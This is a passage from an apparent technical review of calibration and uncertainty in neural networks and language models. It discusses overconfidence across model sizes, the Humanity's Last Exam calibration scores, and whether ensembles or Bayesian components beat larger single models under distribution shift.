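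Small differences between the methods may also be due to chance. This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.035. The larger model's ECE of 0.025 is smaller than that. The improvement from 0.248 is too large to be luck, but the ECE on another 198 questions could easily be several times higher than 0.025.

Calibration on mathematics, the training task, was a poor guide to which reward would work better under distribution shift. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidences, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.028. On SimpleQA, where the task had shifted, the swapped version's ECE was 0.529, much worse than CALIBER's 0.296.

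### Does size change confidence or only accuracy?

In the eleven small models described earlier, Shen found that larger ones were better calibrated because their accuracy rose while their high stated confidence hardly changed. In the same data, confidence also changed little when the models moved from school science questions to TruthfulQA.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy and average confidence fell between the two tests.

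| Model | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 22.1 | 2.7 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy at every model size. The largest Qwen model had the highest ratio in the table, with confidence falling about a fifth as much as accuracy, but the increase with size is small and irregular. The larger Qwen models were better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. On the science questions, AUROC rose from 0.52 for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.66 for the largest. High accuracy didn't guarantee this ability, since the largest Gemma model was right 89 percent of the time with an AUROC of 0.51.

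Such high confidence also limits what temperature scaling can do. When Shen applied it to a stated percentage, a higher temperature moved the percentage towards 50 but never below it. A model whose stated confidence is always above 50 percent, but which is right less than half the time, therefore stays overconfident at any temperature. The smallest Qwen model was right on 22.4 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift every confidence down, reduced it to 0.060. Shen fitted both corrections to 200 labelled TruthfulQA questions, which someone facing an unfamiliar task would not have.

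To control for accuracy, Hager and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) only on questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. Each model was 54.3 percent accurate on these 1,436 questions, which came from a harder version of MMLU. The Brier score got worse as size increased, by a large amount from 8 to 12 billion parameters and a smaller amount from 12 to 14 billion. They conclude that scale may worsen calibration on difficult questions when accuracy is the same.

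That conclusion is weakly supported because three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The confidence estimates also came from probes, not from the models themselves. These probes were small classifiers that read each model's internal state, and the researchers had trained them on questions that were easy for all three models. A probe trained on few examples of mistakes may be overconfident on hard questions even if the model contains a usable signal of its uncertainty.

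Matching the models on accuracy may itself have produced the trend. On the full test, Llama answered 36.6 percent of questions correctly, Gemma 52.6 percent and Phi-4 68.0 percent. Keeping only the questions on which all three agreed raised Llama's accuracy by about 18 points and lowered Phi-4's by about 14. Even if their confidence stayed the same, Llama would look less overconfident and Phi-4 more so. This is the problem described earlier with selecting questions by outcome. On the full test, the probe that read Phi-4's state after its answer had the best Brier score of the three, 0.265 against Llama's 0.423.

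Hager and colleagues also trained probes on weakened versions of the models, which made more mistakes on easy questions. When they applied these probes to the original models, the Brier scores at matched accuracy stayed fairly steady across model sizes. The original models had not changed, so at least part of the apparent effect of size came from what the probes had learned to recognise.

### Humanity's Last Exam

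The most widely reported figures on overconfidence in deployed models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Models give a confidence between 0 and 100 percent with each answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports their root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. When the test first appeared, models had calibration errors above 80. In November 2026, the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39, while the second-ranked model had an accuracy of 46.5 percent and an error of 20.

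The table compares several entries with a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but always claims 95 percent confidence. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the models from Kimi K2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3 come from Han, Lee and colleagues' *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (2025).

| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error at a constant 95% confidence |
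|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 87 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 59 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 49 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 49 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 40 |

The leading model's calibration error is almost exactly what a model would get by claiming the same confidence in every answer. Its error is less than half of o1's, but higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80 percent accuracy on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. At that accuracy, a model that claimed 95 percent confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only 15.

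The second-placed model has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20 instead of 51, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Its average confidence cannot be higher than about 67 percent, far below o1's 93 percent. Training is a plausible cause, but developers of leading models seldom publish the models' sizes or training methods, so we cannot tell from the leaderboard whether training or size is responsible.

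A lower calibration error on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100, its calibration error rose only from 34 to 36. The model's original confidences were spread almost evenly across the scale and had little visible relation to whether its answers were right. Because most answers on the test are wrong, lowering average confidence reduces the calibration error regardless of which answers get the lower confidence.

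Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which shows whether their confidence fell on harder questions. The last column divides the drop in confidence between the two tests by the drop in accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K to Last Exam (%) | Confidence, GSM8K to Last Exam (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4 to 8.0 | 100 to 93 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 to 13.4 | 100 to 96 | 0.05 |
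| o4-mini | 96.9 to 18.1 | 99 to 77 | 0.28 |
| o3 | 96.7 to 20.3 | 84 to 55 | 0.38 |

(The Last Exam figures for o3-mini cover only questions without images.) The confidence of the newer models, o3 and o4-mini, responded more to difficulty but still fell much less than their accuracy. Since o3-mini and o4-mini are both small models for their generation, the difference between them probably comes more from training than from size. But o3 was underconfident on the easy problems, with a calibration error of 24. Asking it to explain its confidence reduced that error to 9, even though it gave no explanation. One sentence in the prompt can therefore change measured calibration by more than many differences between models.

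How the organisers chose questions also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, which the organisers tested on several leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if those models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. Experts then reviewed the roughly 13,000 questions that passed.

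Choosing test questions by whether the model answered them correctly can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90 percent confidence in each answer and gets 900 right. If the test keeps only the 100 it got wrong, its accuracy on the test is zero.

This selection also affects later models if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a newer model is also right on 90 percent of the original questions, with 90 percent confidence, but misses half of the 100 questions the older model missed. On those 100 questions, it has 90 percent confidence and 50 percent accuracy. This effect should weaken as models become less like the ones that filtered the questions. Part of the fall in calibration error since the exam's release may therefore not come from better calibration.

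Mistakes in the answer key also add some error. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam, so such mistakes might affect around 5 percent of it. That is too little to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50, but it would matter for a model close to perfect calibration.

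### Forecasting future events

Forecasting avoids some of these problems because nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. The outcomes cannot be in the training data, and the organisers cannot select questions because models got them wrong. Conditions may also have changed since training, as they do in ordinary use. But forecasting questions can still be familiar, since a question about next month's inflation rate resembles thousands of earlier ones.

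One way to judge language models on such questions is to compare them with people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots built on language models. It usually bases the scores on 100 times the logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened.

A lead of 20 points per question on this formula would mean that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so the bots could not close such a gap by overstating their confidence.

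But equal scores don't imply equal calibration. Suppose a professional gives 80 percent to the outcome they consider likelier on every yes-or-no question and is right 80 percent of the time, while a bot gives 90 percent and is right 82 percent of the time. The professional is perfectly calibrated and the bot is overconfident by eight points, but their log losses are almost the same, at 0.500 and 0.501, because the bot is right more often. To separate accuracy from calibration, researchers would need to compare the bots' probabilities with how often the events happened.

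Such a contest also tests whole systems rather than single models. A bot may search the news, ask a model the same question many times, combine several models and adjust the final probability. Combining bots into a team adds more averaging, which can correct individual bots' errors. So if bots catch up with professionals, the reason could be larger models, better training or better systems around the models. To test the effect of size, researchers would need to give the same questions and news articles to several sizes of one model, and record each model's probabilities before any averaging or adjustment.

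## Can one larger model replace an ensemble?

Averaging the forecasts of several models often makes them more accurate and better calibrated. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues and by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of image classifiers held up best under distribution shift, so a single larger model has to match an ensemble to replace it. Larger image classifiers usually can. Among language models, one large model tends to predict text better than several small ones with the same total budget, but its advantage shrinks as the models grow.

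### How an ensemble expresses uncertainty

The networks in a deep ensemble have the same architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights and usually processes the examples in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities.

Suppose two networks classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. One gives cat a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.45, so the ensemble's forecast is 0.70. A simple measure of uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0 for a certain forecast and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. For the ensemble it is 1 − 0.70² − 0.30² = 0.42. For the two members it is 0.095 and 0.495, or 0.295 on average. The difference is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes:

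total uncertainty = average member uncertainty + disagreement

0.42 = 0.295 + 0.125

Entropy, which researchers use more often, splits the same way. In this example, the total uncertainty of 0.88 bits is the sum of 0.64 bits of average member uncertainty and 0.24 bits of disagreement between members.

Now suppose both networks give cat a probability of 0.70 on another photograph. The forecast is again 0.70 and the total uncertainty is again 0.42, but the disagreement is zero. Calibration depends only on the forecast, so the difference in disagreement does not affect it. A single network does not provide a measure of disagreement. Many researchers interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average member uncertainty as aleatoric.

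Disagreement between ensemble members can understate their epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, when the members are ignorant of the same thing. For example, two people who know no Swahili will both put 50 percent on "kichwa" meaning head. They agree, even though all of their uncertainty is epistemic.

Averaging also affects calibration directly. In the first photograph, one network is 0.95 confident in cat and the other is 0.55 confident in dog. Their average confidence is 0.75, but the ensemble's is only 0.70. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' average, and averaging usually raises accuracy, so it reduces overconfidence. If the members are already well calibrated, the ensemble tends to be underconfident. This helps explain why the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once their members are properly calibrated, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy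 deep learning* (2026) reports in a review that calls them the de facto gold standard.

Disagreement is also exactly the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on the average of its members' scores. If the first photograph shows a cat, the members' Brier scores, summed over both classes, are 0.005 and 0.605. Their average is 0.305, and the ensemble's score is 0.18, which is 0.125 better. If it shows a dog, the members' average is 1.105 and the ensemble's score is 0.98, again 0.125 better. A larger single network might achieve the same improvement in another way.

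### Matching an ensemble with one wider network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues make the strongest case that one larger model can replace an ensemble. They tested the common explanation that ensembles work because networks trained on the same data agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. They trained five copies of each of ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and used ensembles of three designs for ImageNet. The shifted tests included new photographs collected the same way as the originals, photographs of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

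The networks disagreed more on shifted images, but each network was also less certain about those images, and networks that are individually uncertain tend to disagree on familiar images too. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. If disagreement were a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it would still be higher on the shifted images, but it was almost identical. The difference was about 1 percent in their main examples and a few percent or statistically insignificant in most others, with scattered exceptions among the corrupted images.

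So once the members' individual uncertainty is known, their disagreement adds little information about whether an image is unfamiliar. This is a property of deep ensembles, and it does not follow mathematically from splitting uncertainty into these two parts. On a small artificial problem, Abe and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process, a method that can exactly average over all the functions consistent with the data. Its predictions varied more at points far from the data than near it, even where the noise in the outcome was the same.

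The researchers then looked for a single network that performed as well as an ensemble. The table compares a WideResNet-18-4, a residual network with extra filters in each layer, with two ensembles of smaller networks. Its Brier scores were nearly identical to those of both ensembles.

| Ensemble members | Test images | Ensemble accuracy (%) | Wide network accuracy (%) | Brier score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
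| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 0.084 |
| ResNet-18 | New photographs, same procedure | 86.1 | 86.3 | 0.210 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 0.093 |
| VGG-11 | Same classes, another source | 67.9 | 68.8 | 0.48 |

The ResNet ensemble and the wide network could have the same average improvement over a single ResNet-18 but do better on different images. Abe and colleagues therefore measured each one's improvement on every image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

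These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because both improvements are measured from the same single ResNet-18. If that network is badly wrong about an image, almost any other model will improve on it. Even if the three models' scores were unrelated and equally variable, the improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The controls are therefore more informative. Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar accuracy, and separately replaced the wide network with another ensemble. No comparison showed a statistically significant difference from the original pairing. An ensemble and a large network seem to improve on the same images about as much as two large networks or two ensembles do.

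Finally, they tested whether ensembles do better on shifted images than their results on familiar images predict. They plotted the two results against each other for hundreds of single networks and ensembles. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score. Even ensembles that mixed different designs did no better than this trend predicted.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. Abe and colleagues measured root-mean-square calibration error and again found no advantage for ensembles over single networks with similar in-distribution error. In a linear fit, in-distribution calibration error explained 79 percent of the variation in calibration error under shift on CIFAR-10. It explained only 11 percent on ImageNet, because the networks fell into two groups, so matching models on in-distribution calibration does little to make the ImageNet comparison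 fair. By ordinary ECE, ensembles were somewhat more robust on the new CIFAR-10 photographs, but mostly not on the other two pairs of datasets.

Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the filters in one network did not reproduce an ensemble's advantage. Abe and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding because they chose a large network that did match the ensemble. They acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. They compared models with equal performance, so their results don't show which option performs better with the same amount of computation.

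### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

If a larger network behaves like an ensemble, then several larger networks should behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reasons that the disagreement between the members would then approach zero as the group of networks inside each one grows, because all the members approach the same forecast. For example, suppose individual networks' probabilities for some class vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.20. If each member is itself the average of 16 networks, the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

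To demonstrate this, Kirsch took 24 CIFAR-10 networks and combined them into larger and larger groups, starting with 24 single networks and ending with two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them fell steadily and became slightly less useful for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

This experiment also shows why lower disagreement between groups does not mean miscalibration. The average of all 24 networks is the same however they are grouped, so the forecast, its accuracy and its calibration error are the same too. Disagreement within a group becomes part of that group's own uncertainty, and the total uncertainty stays constant. In the cat example, a group that contains both networks forecasts 0.70 and has an uncertainty of 0.42. Another such group would agree with it, but their joint forecast would still be 0.70, which is no more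 confident.

Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that a wide network acts like an ensemble internally. Each layer would add up signals from many units, much as an ensemble averages many predictions, and the differences between units would cancel out. This has some theoretical support, because under certain conditions infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their starting weights, so all members of an ensemble of them would make the same predictions. Kirsch calls the connection speculative.

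Kirsch trained ten simple networks at each of several widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy hardly changed with width, but disagreement among the ten fell as the networks got wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar images. The table shows how well the ensembles distinguished digits from pictures of clothing. Its second column gives how much higher the average disagreement was on clothing than on digits.

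| Width | Extra disagreement on clothing | AUROC using disagreement | AUROC using total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Detection improved slightly with width, even though the extra disagreement on clothing almost halved, because unfamiliar images still generally ranked above familiar ones. A fixed threshold chosen for the narrow networks would probably miss more unfamiliar images with the wide ones, but lowering it could fix this. Total entropy, which doesn't need to be split into components, was a slightly better detector at every width. The result may not hold for harder images, since Kirsch notes that other researchers found detection got considerably worse when they trained similar networks on CIFAR-10.

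Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on digits, selecting a different subset of its weights for each. The ten disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks, but their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy. In large ImageNet classifiers, Kirsch used different regions of the image to produce separate predictions. In the convolutional classifiers, disagreement between regions predicted errors better than the original network's entropy did, but calibration error was worse before temperature scaling. The extraction shows that a large network can contain diverse parts, but it does not prove that large networks agree because they average over those parts.

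Other evidence on size is inconsistent. Rosso and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with model size, presumably because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, but it rose, stayed flat or fell depending on the method and the design. None of those experiments used deep ensembles, and most used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to vary its predictions. In the vision transformers, where uncertainty fell, the exponents were smaller than 0.2, so a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce it by less than 37 percent.

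Rosso and colleagues found more regular results when they varied the amount of data. Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all followed approximate power laws in deep ensembles of five and ten networks, and with other methods. So did the uncertainty of dropout networks on corrupted images. In a simple statistical model whose parameters the data can determine, the variance due to not knowing the parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten times as much data removes 90 percent of it. The neural networks shared no such rate. Rosso and colleagues report that the exponents varied unpredictably with design choices, and that with one training method, epistemic uncertainty even rose as data increased. A curve fitted to one set-up is therefore unreliable for predicting uncertainty in another.

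### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement also misses any error that all the members make. If ten language models are all too small to learn the rules of chess, they may agree closely on how likely each next move is and all be wrong. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call this error invisible because comparing the members cannot reveal it.

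They start from a language model's log loss on the next piece of text. Some of the loss is irreducible, since a sentence can continue in several reasonable ways. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model it equals the information about the next word that the model failed to extract from the text so far. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat this as the model's true epistemic uncertainty and split it in two:

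reducible loss of an average member = spread + reducible loss of the ensemble

The spread is how much averaging the members lowers the loss. It is the counterpart of disagreement in the Brier-score example, and it is the visible part. The ensemble's remaining reducible loss is the invisible part. (They average the members' log probabilities and rescale the result so that it sums to one, but averaging the probabilities themselves gave similar trends.)

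The study covers 72 combinations of publicly available models and a new family of small models that predict text one character at a time. In three public families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, the ensemble members are separate training runs of the same design. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations, so their members also differ in training data and method. The researchers tested all the models on web pages from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data.

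Spread fell with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part of the reducible loss fell faster in every family. The table shows the reductions that the fitted exponents imply for a tenfold increase in parameters. The last column gives the projected share of reducible loss that would be visible at a trillion parameters. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the irreducible loss.

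| Family | Fall in spread (%) | Fall in invisible loss (%) | Visible share at 1 trillion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 37 | 48 | 19 (12–23) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31 | 43 | 17 (10–20) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30 | 45 | 19 (11–23) |
| Qwen | 24 | 47 | 33 (17–42) |
| Delphi | 37 | 53 | 20 (11–25) |
| Character models | 17 | 32 | 13 (11–14) |

For example, Delphi models with 0.45 billion parameters had an estimated reducible loss of 0.348 per byte of text, of which 0.031, or 9 percent, was visible. With 9.7 billion parameters, the reducible loss was 0.129 and the visible part 0.016, or 13 percent. Disagreement had halved, yet it accounted for more of the remaining uncertainty. (The larger Delphi models also trained on more data, so size is not the only cause.)

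Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that the share of epistemic uncertainty visible in an ensemble's disagreement is growing, but it is small. Even at a trillion parameters, the central projections leave between two thirds and seven eighths of the epistemic uncertainty invisible. Treating an ensemble's disagreement as all of its epistemic uncertainty would therefore severely underestimate that uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the laws Rosso and colleagues found likewise describe only the visible part.

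The finding that the visible share grows with model size depends on an assumption about the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate this loss at 0.317 per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. If it were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the model family, the public models' visible share would shrink with size. That seems unlikely but is hard to rule out. The measurements of spread don't depend on this estimate.

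The study also provides direct evidence that models can disagree less without becoming worse calibrated. According to the fitted curve for the Qwen pairs, spread fell by roughly a third between about 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Over almost the same range, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5's next-token predictions fell by 0.007, then stayed about the same up to 72 billion parameters. All the Qwen and Pythia models had an ECE below 0.017. But these tests used ordinary web text, so they don't show whether the models are also well calibrated on unfamiliar material.

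### Several models or one for the same budget

The two power laws imply that, as N grows, two models with N parameters each should eventually outperform one model with 2N parameters trained on the same data. Compared with a single N-parameter model, the pair gains the spread, and the larger model gains whatever doubling the size achieves. Both gains shrink as N grows, but the gain from doubling shrinks faster.

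In an invented example, doubling the size of a model with N billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.050·N^(−0.30), and pairing it with a second model of the same size lowers the loss by 0.020·N^(−0.15). At 1 billion parameters, doubling lowers the loss by 0.050 and pairing lowers it by 0.020. At 100 billion, the gains are 0.013 and 0.010. They become equal at about 450 billion, and above that size the pair is better. The crossover is very sensitive to the numbers. If the gain from pairing were a fifth smaller at every size, the crossover would move to about 2 trillion.

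The real estimates are just as uncertain. For Pythia models trained on the same data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that a pair will overtake one larger model at between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, where they compared a pair with a single larger model at equal training compute, the range is 20 to 750 billion. Both ranges include only uncertainty about the irreducible loss, not other errors in the fits.

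The lower figure for Pythia is about 7,000 times the size of the largest models in its main ensembles. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that extrapolations of loss can differ widely over much shorter ranges. The fitted formulas also can't all hold indefinitely. If total reducible loss followed a power law that fell faster than the spread, the spread would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible because it is only the visible part of that loss. Separate power laws for the visible and invisible parts avoid this problem and fit the present data about equally well.

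At the sizes tested, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger single model, though the difference generally shrank with size. In one close comparison, two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a combined loss of 0.5594, better than the 0.5650 of a single model with 759 million parameters and the same training data. But a single model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data for about the same total compute as the pair, also reached 0.5594. In this comparison, the pair therefore had an advantage if training data was limited, but not if only compute was. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention other work in which ensembles beat larger models when training reused the same data many times.

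Ensembles did better on specialist text: chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and mathematical proofs in the language Lean. On this material the spread could be several times higher than on web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. Some of the material may have been in the training data, so it is uncertain how unfamiliar it was, and there were only 32 passages of each kind. Even so, this is the best evidence that ensembles of language models offer an advantage over single models under distribution shift.

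### Ensembles that share their training

Training a frontier language model several times is so expensive that few developers would do it just to measure disagreement. They would rather train one model most of the way and then let several copies diverge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with character models of up to 170 million parameters. The copies started from the same partly trained model and saw the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully separate models, the share of the spread that they lost was approximately

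0.857 × (fraction of training in common)^0.445.

| Training in common | Spread lost | Training cost saved for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing even a short initial part of training substantially reduces the spread between copies. Sharing half the training saves a quarter of the training compute but loses almost two thirds of the spread. The formula is based on only one starting model at each size, and it fails when copies share all their training, because they must then have no spread.

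Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes even less compute. It freezes a trained model and trains only small matrices added to its layers, so each ensemble member is the same model with different added matrices. Pairs made this way from a late checkpoint had only 9 to 18 percent of the spread of independent models. Their combined loss was also higher than that of a single model whose training had continued as normal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not fully tune the LoRA training, so more tuning might improve these results somewhat.

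When Rosso and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty from the LoRA matrices of Phi-2, a small language model, the estimate stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They suspect that extensive pretraining had already saturated it. The result may also reflect a limitation of the method, which varies only the added matrices and so cannot detect most of the ways in which separately pretrained models would differ.

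The problem affects image models too. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same region of possible solutions, so an ensemble of them has too little diversity for a meaningful improvement. Roschewitz and colleagues got good results from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, but the members were classifiers with different designs and training losses. BatchEnsemble's members share most of their weights, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 the method closely matched a single network in accuracy and calibration, including under shift.

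Developers could try to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding it. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward while training one of two copies, disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level. But the members' predictions also got worse, which cancelled between 93 and 106 percent of the benefit. Disagreement is useful when each model is about as good as it can be, but making the models worse is an easy way to increase it.

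Little disagreement among the members of a LoRA ensemble doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study that reported good calibration from LoRA ensembles on classification tasks. The study compared these ensembles only with other models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, not with independently trained ones.

### Do the language-model results answer Abe and colleagues?

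Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write that the implications of their work go against those of Abe and colleagues, but both could be right because their comparisons were different. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that performed equally well and found that the ensemble offered no additional benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that used the same resources and predicted that the ensemble will eventually perform better. If a pair of models outperforms a single model that uses the same resources, a still larger single model could match the pair, but it would need more resources.

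Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members about an image predicts how much better a larger network would do on that image. Similarly, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among small models predicts how far their predictions are from those of a much larger model in the same context. In the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54 percent of the variation in this distance, while the entropy of one member explained 10 percent. Disagreement was also a better predictor than entropy in the largest models of the other three public families, but entropy was better at every size in the character models.

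The type of data may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty. Nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph has one clear label, so a network that is uncertain about it usually hasn't learned enough, and uncertainty and disagreement rise together. In text, a model can also be uncertain about the next word because many words would fit. Entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty, and disagreement helps to separate them. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also made different comparisons. Abe and colleagues compared familiar images with shifted ones, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ranked passages of the same recent web text.

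Abe and colleagues looked for extra robustness in ensembles of image classifiers and did not find it. The results on specialist text come closest to challenging that finding. If an ensemble does worse than a larger model on web pages but better on chess games, it does better under shift than its ordinary performance predicts. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't run the test that Abe and colleagues used, which would require comparing ensembles and single models on specialist text after matching their performance on ordinary text.

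They also measured log loss on the specialist text, but not calibration. The ensemble could have lower loss there because its predictions contain more information, or because the single model is overconfident about chess and averaging makes the predictions more cautious. In the second case, slightly raising the single model's temperature might give the same benefit without extra networks. To find out, researchers would have to measure the calibration of both on the specialist text, with temperatures fitted only to ordinary text.

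## Do components built to represent uncertainty do better than plain larger models?

Components built to represent uncertainty have often reduced calibration error on shifted data. In one study, a language model with such components was on average better calibrated than a plain model more than three times its size. But a component can reduce calibration error under shift just by making a network less confident about everything. Few studies have ruled this out by testing a plain network with equally low confidence.

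### Why one output distribution may not be enough

Suppose a forecaster has two coins, one known to be fair and the other known to have either two heads or two tails, but not which. For a single toss of either coin, the forecaster should give heads a probability of 50 percent. Over two tosses, the probability of getting heads both times is 25 percent for the fair coin and 50 percent for the other. An ordinary classifier outputs one distribution per input, so it would output 50 percent for both coins and fail to distinguish them.

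In the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) argues that miscalibration is a structural problem, because ordinary networks have no mechanism for quantifying their own uncertainty. On this view, larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration but don't remove its cause.

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, propose a remedy. Ordinary training finds one set of weights. Bayesian deep learning instead keeps a probability distribution over many sets, favouring those that fit the training data. With θ for the weights and D for the training data, the forecast for an input x is the average

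p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

As in an ensemble, the forecast is less confident when the plausible sets of weights give different predictions. Papamarkou and colleagues expect this to be most valuable when large networks are used outside the domain of their training data.

One reply is that many decisions need only the combined probability. Suppose a treatment benefits a patient who has a disease by 10 points and harms one who doesn't by 5 points. If the probability of disease is 50 percent, treatment gives an average benefit of 2.5 points, whether the 50 percent comes from chance or from ignorance.

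The distinction matters when someone can learn more before deciding. Suppose a test would show whether the patient's chance of disease is really 90 percent or 10 percent. The doctor would then treat only in the first case, where treatment is worth 8.5 points. That averages 4.25 points over both cases, 1.75 more than treating without the test. If the 50 percent were pure chance, the test would be worth nothing. Papamarkou and colleagues similarly mention postponing a decision until more data arrive.

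The reply therefore addresses only part of the Bayesian case. Averaging over weights also changes the combined probability, and the new probability may be better calibrated under shift. Whether it is better calibrated is the question that matters for the calibration gap, and it has to be tested empirically.

Papamarkou and colleagues' own example doesn't settle whether components built to represent uncertainty do better than plain larger models. They asked two chatbots, Bing Chat and a version of Llama 2, whether a formula for sulphuric acid stood for osmium tetroxide. Both said it did, with 100 and 90 percent confidence. But Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, whose calibration error on multiple-choice questions had risen tenfold during post-training, so its overconfidence may have come from that training rather than from a missing component.

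They also concede that estimating uncertainty should take no more computation than ordinary prediction, because otherwise it might be wiser to use the computation to make the model more accurate. A component built to represent uncertainty therefore has to do better than a plain model given the same computation.

### Distance-aware networks

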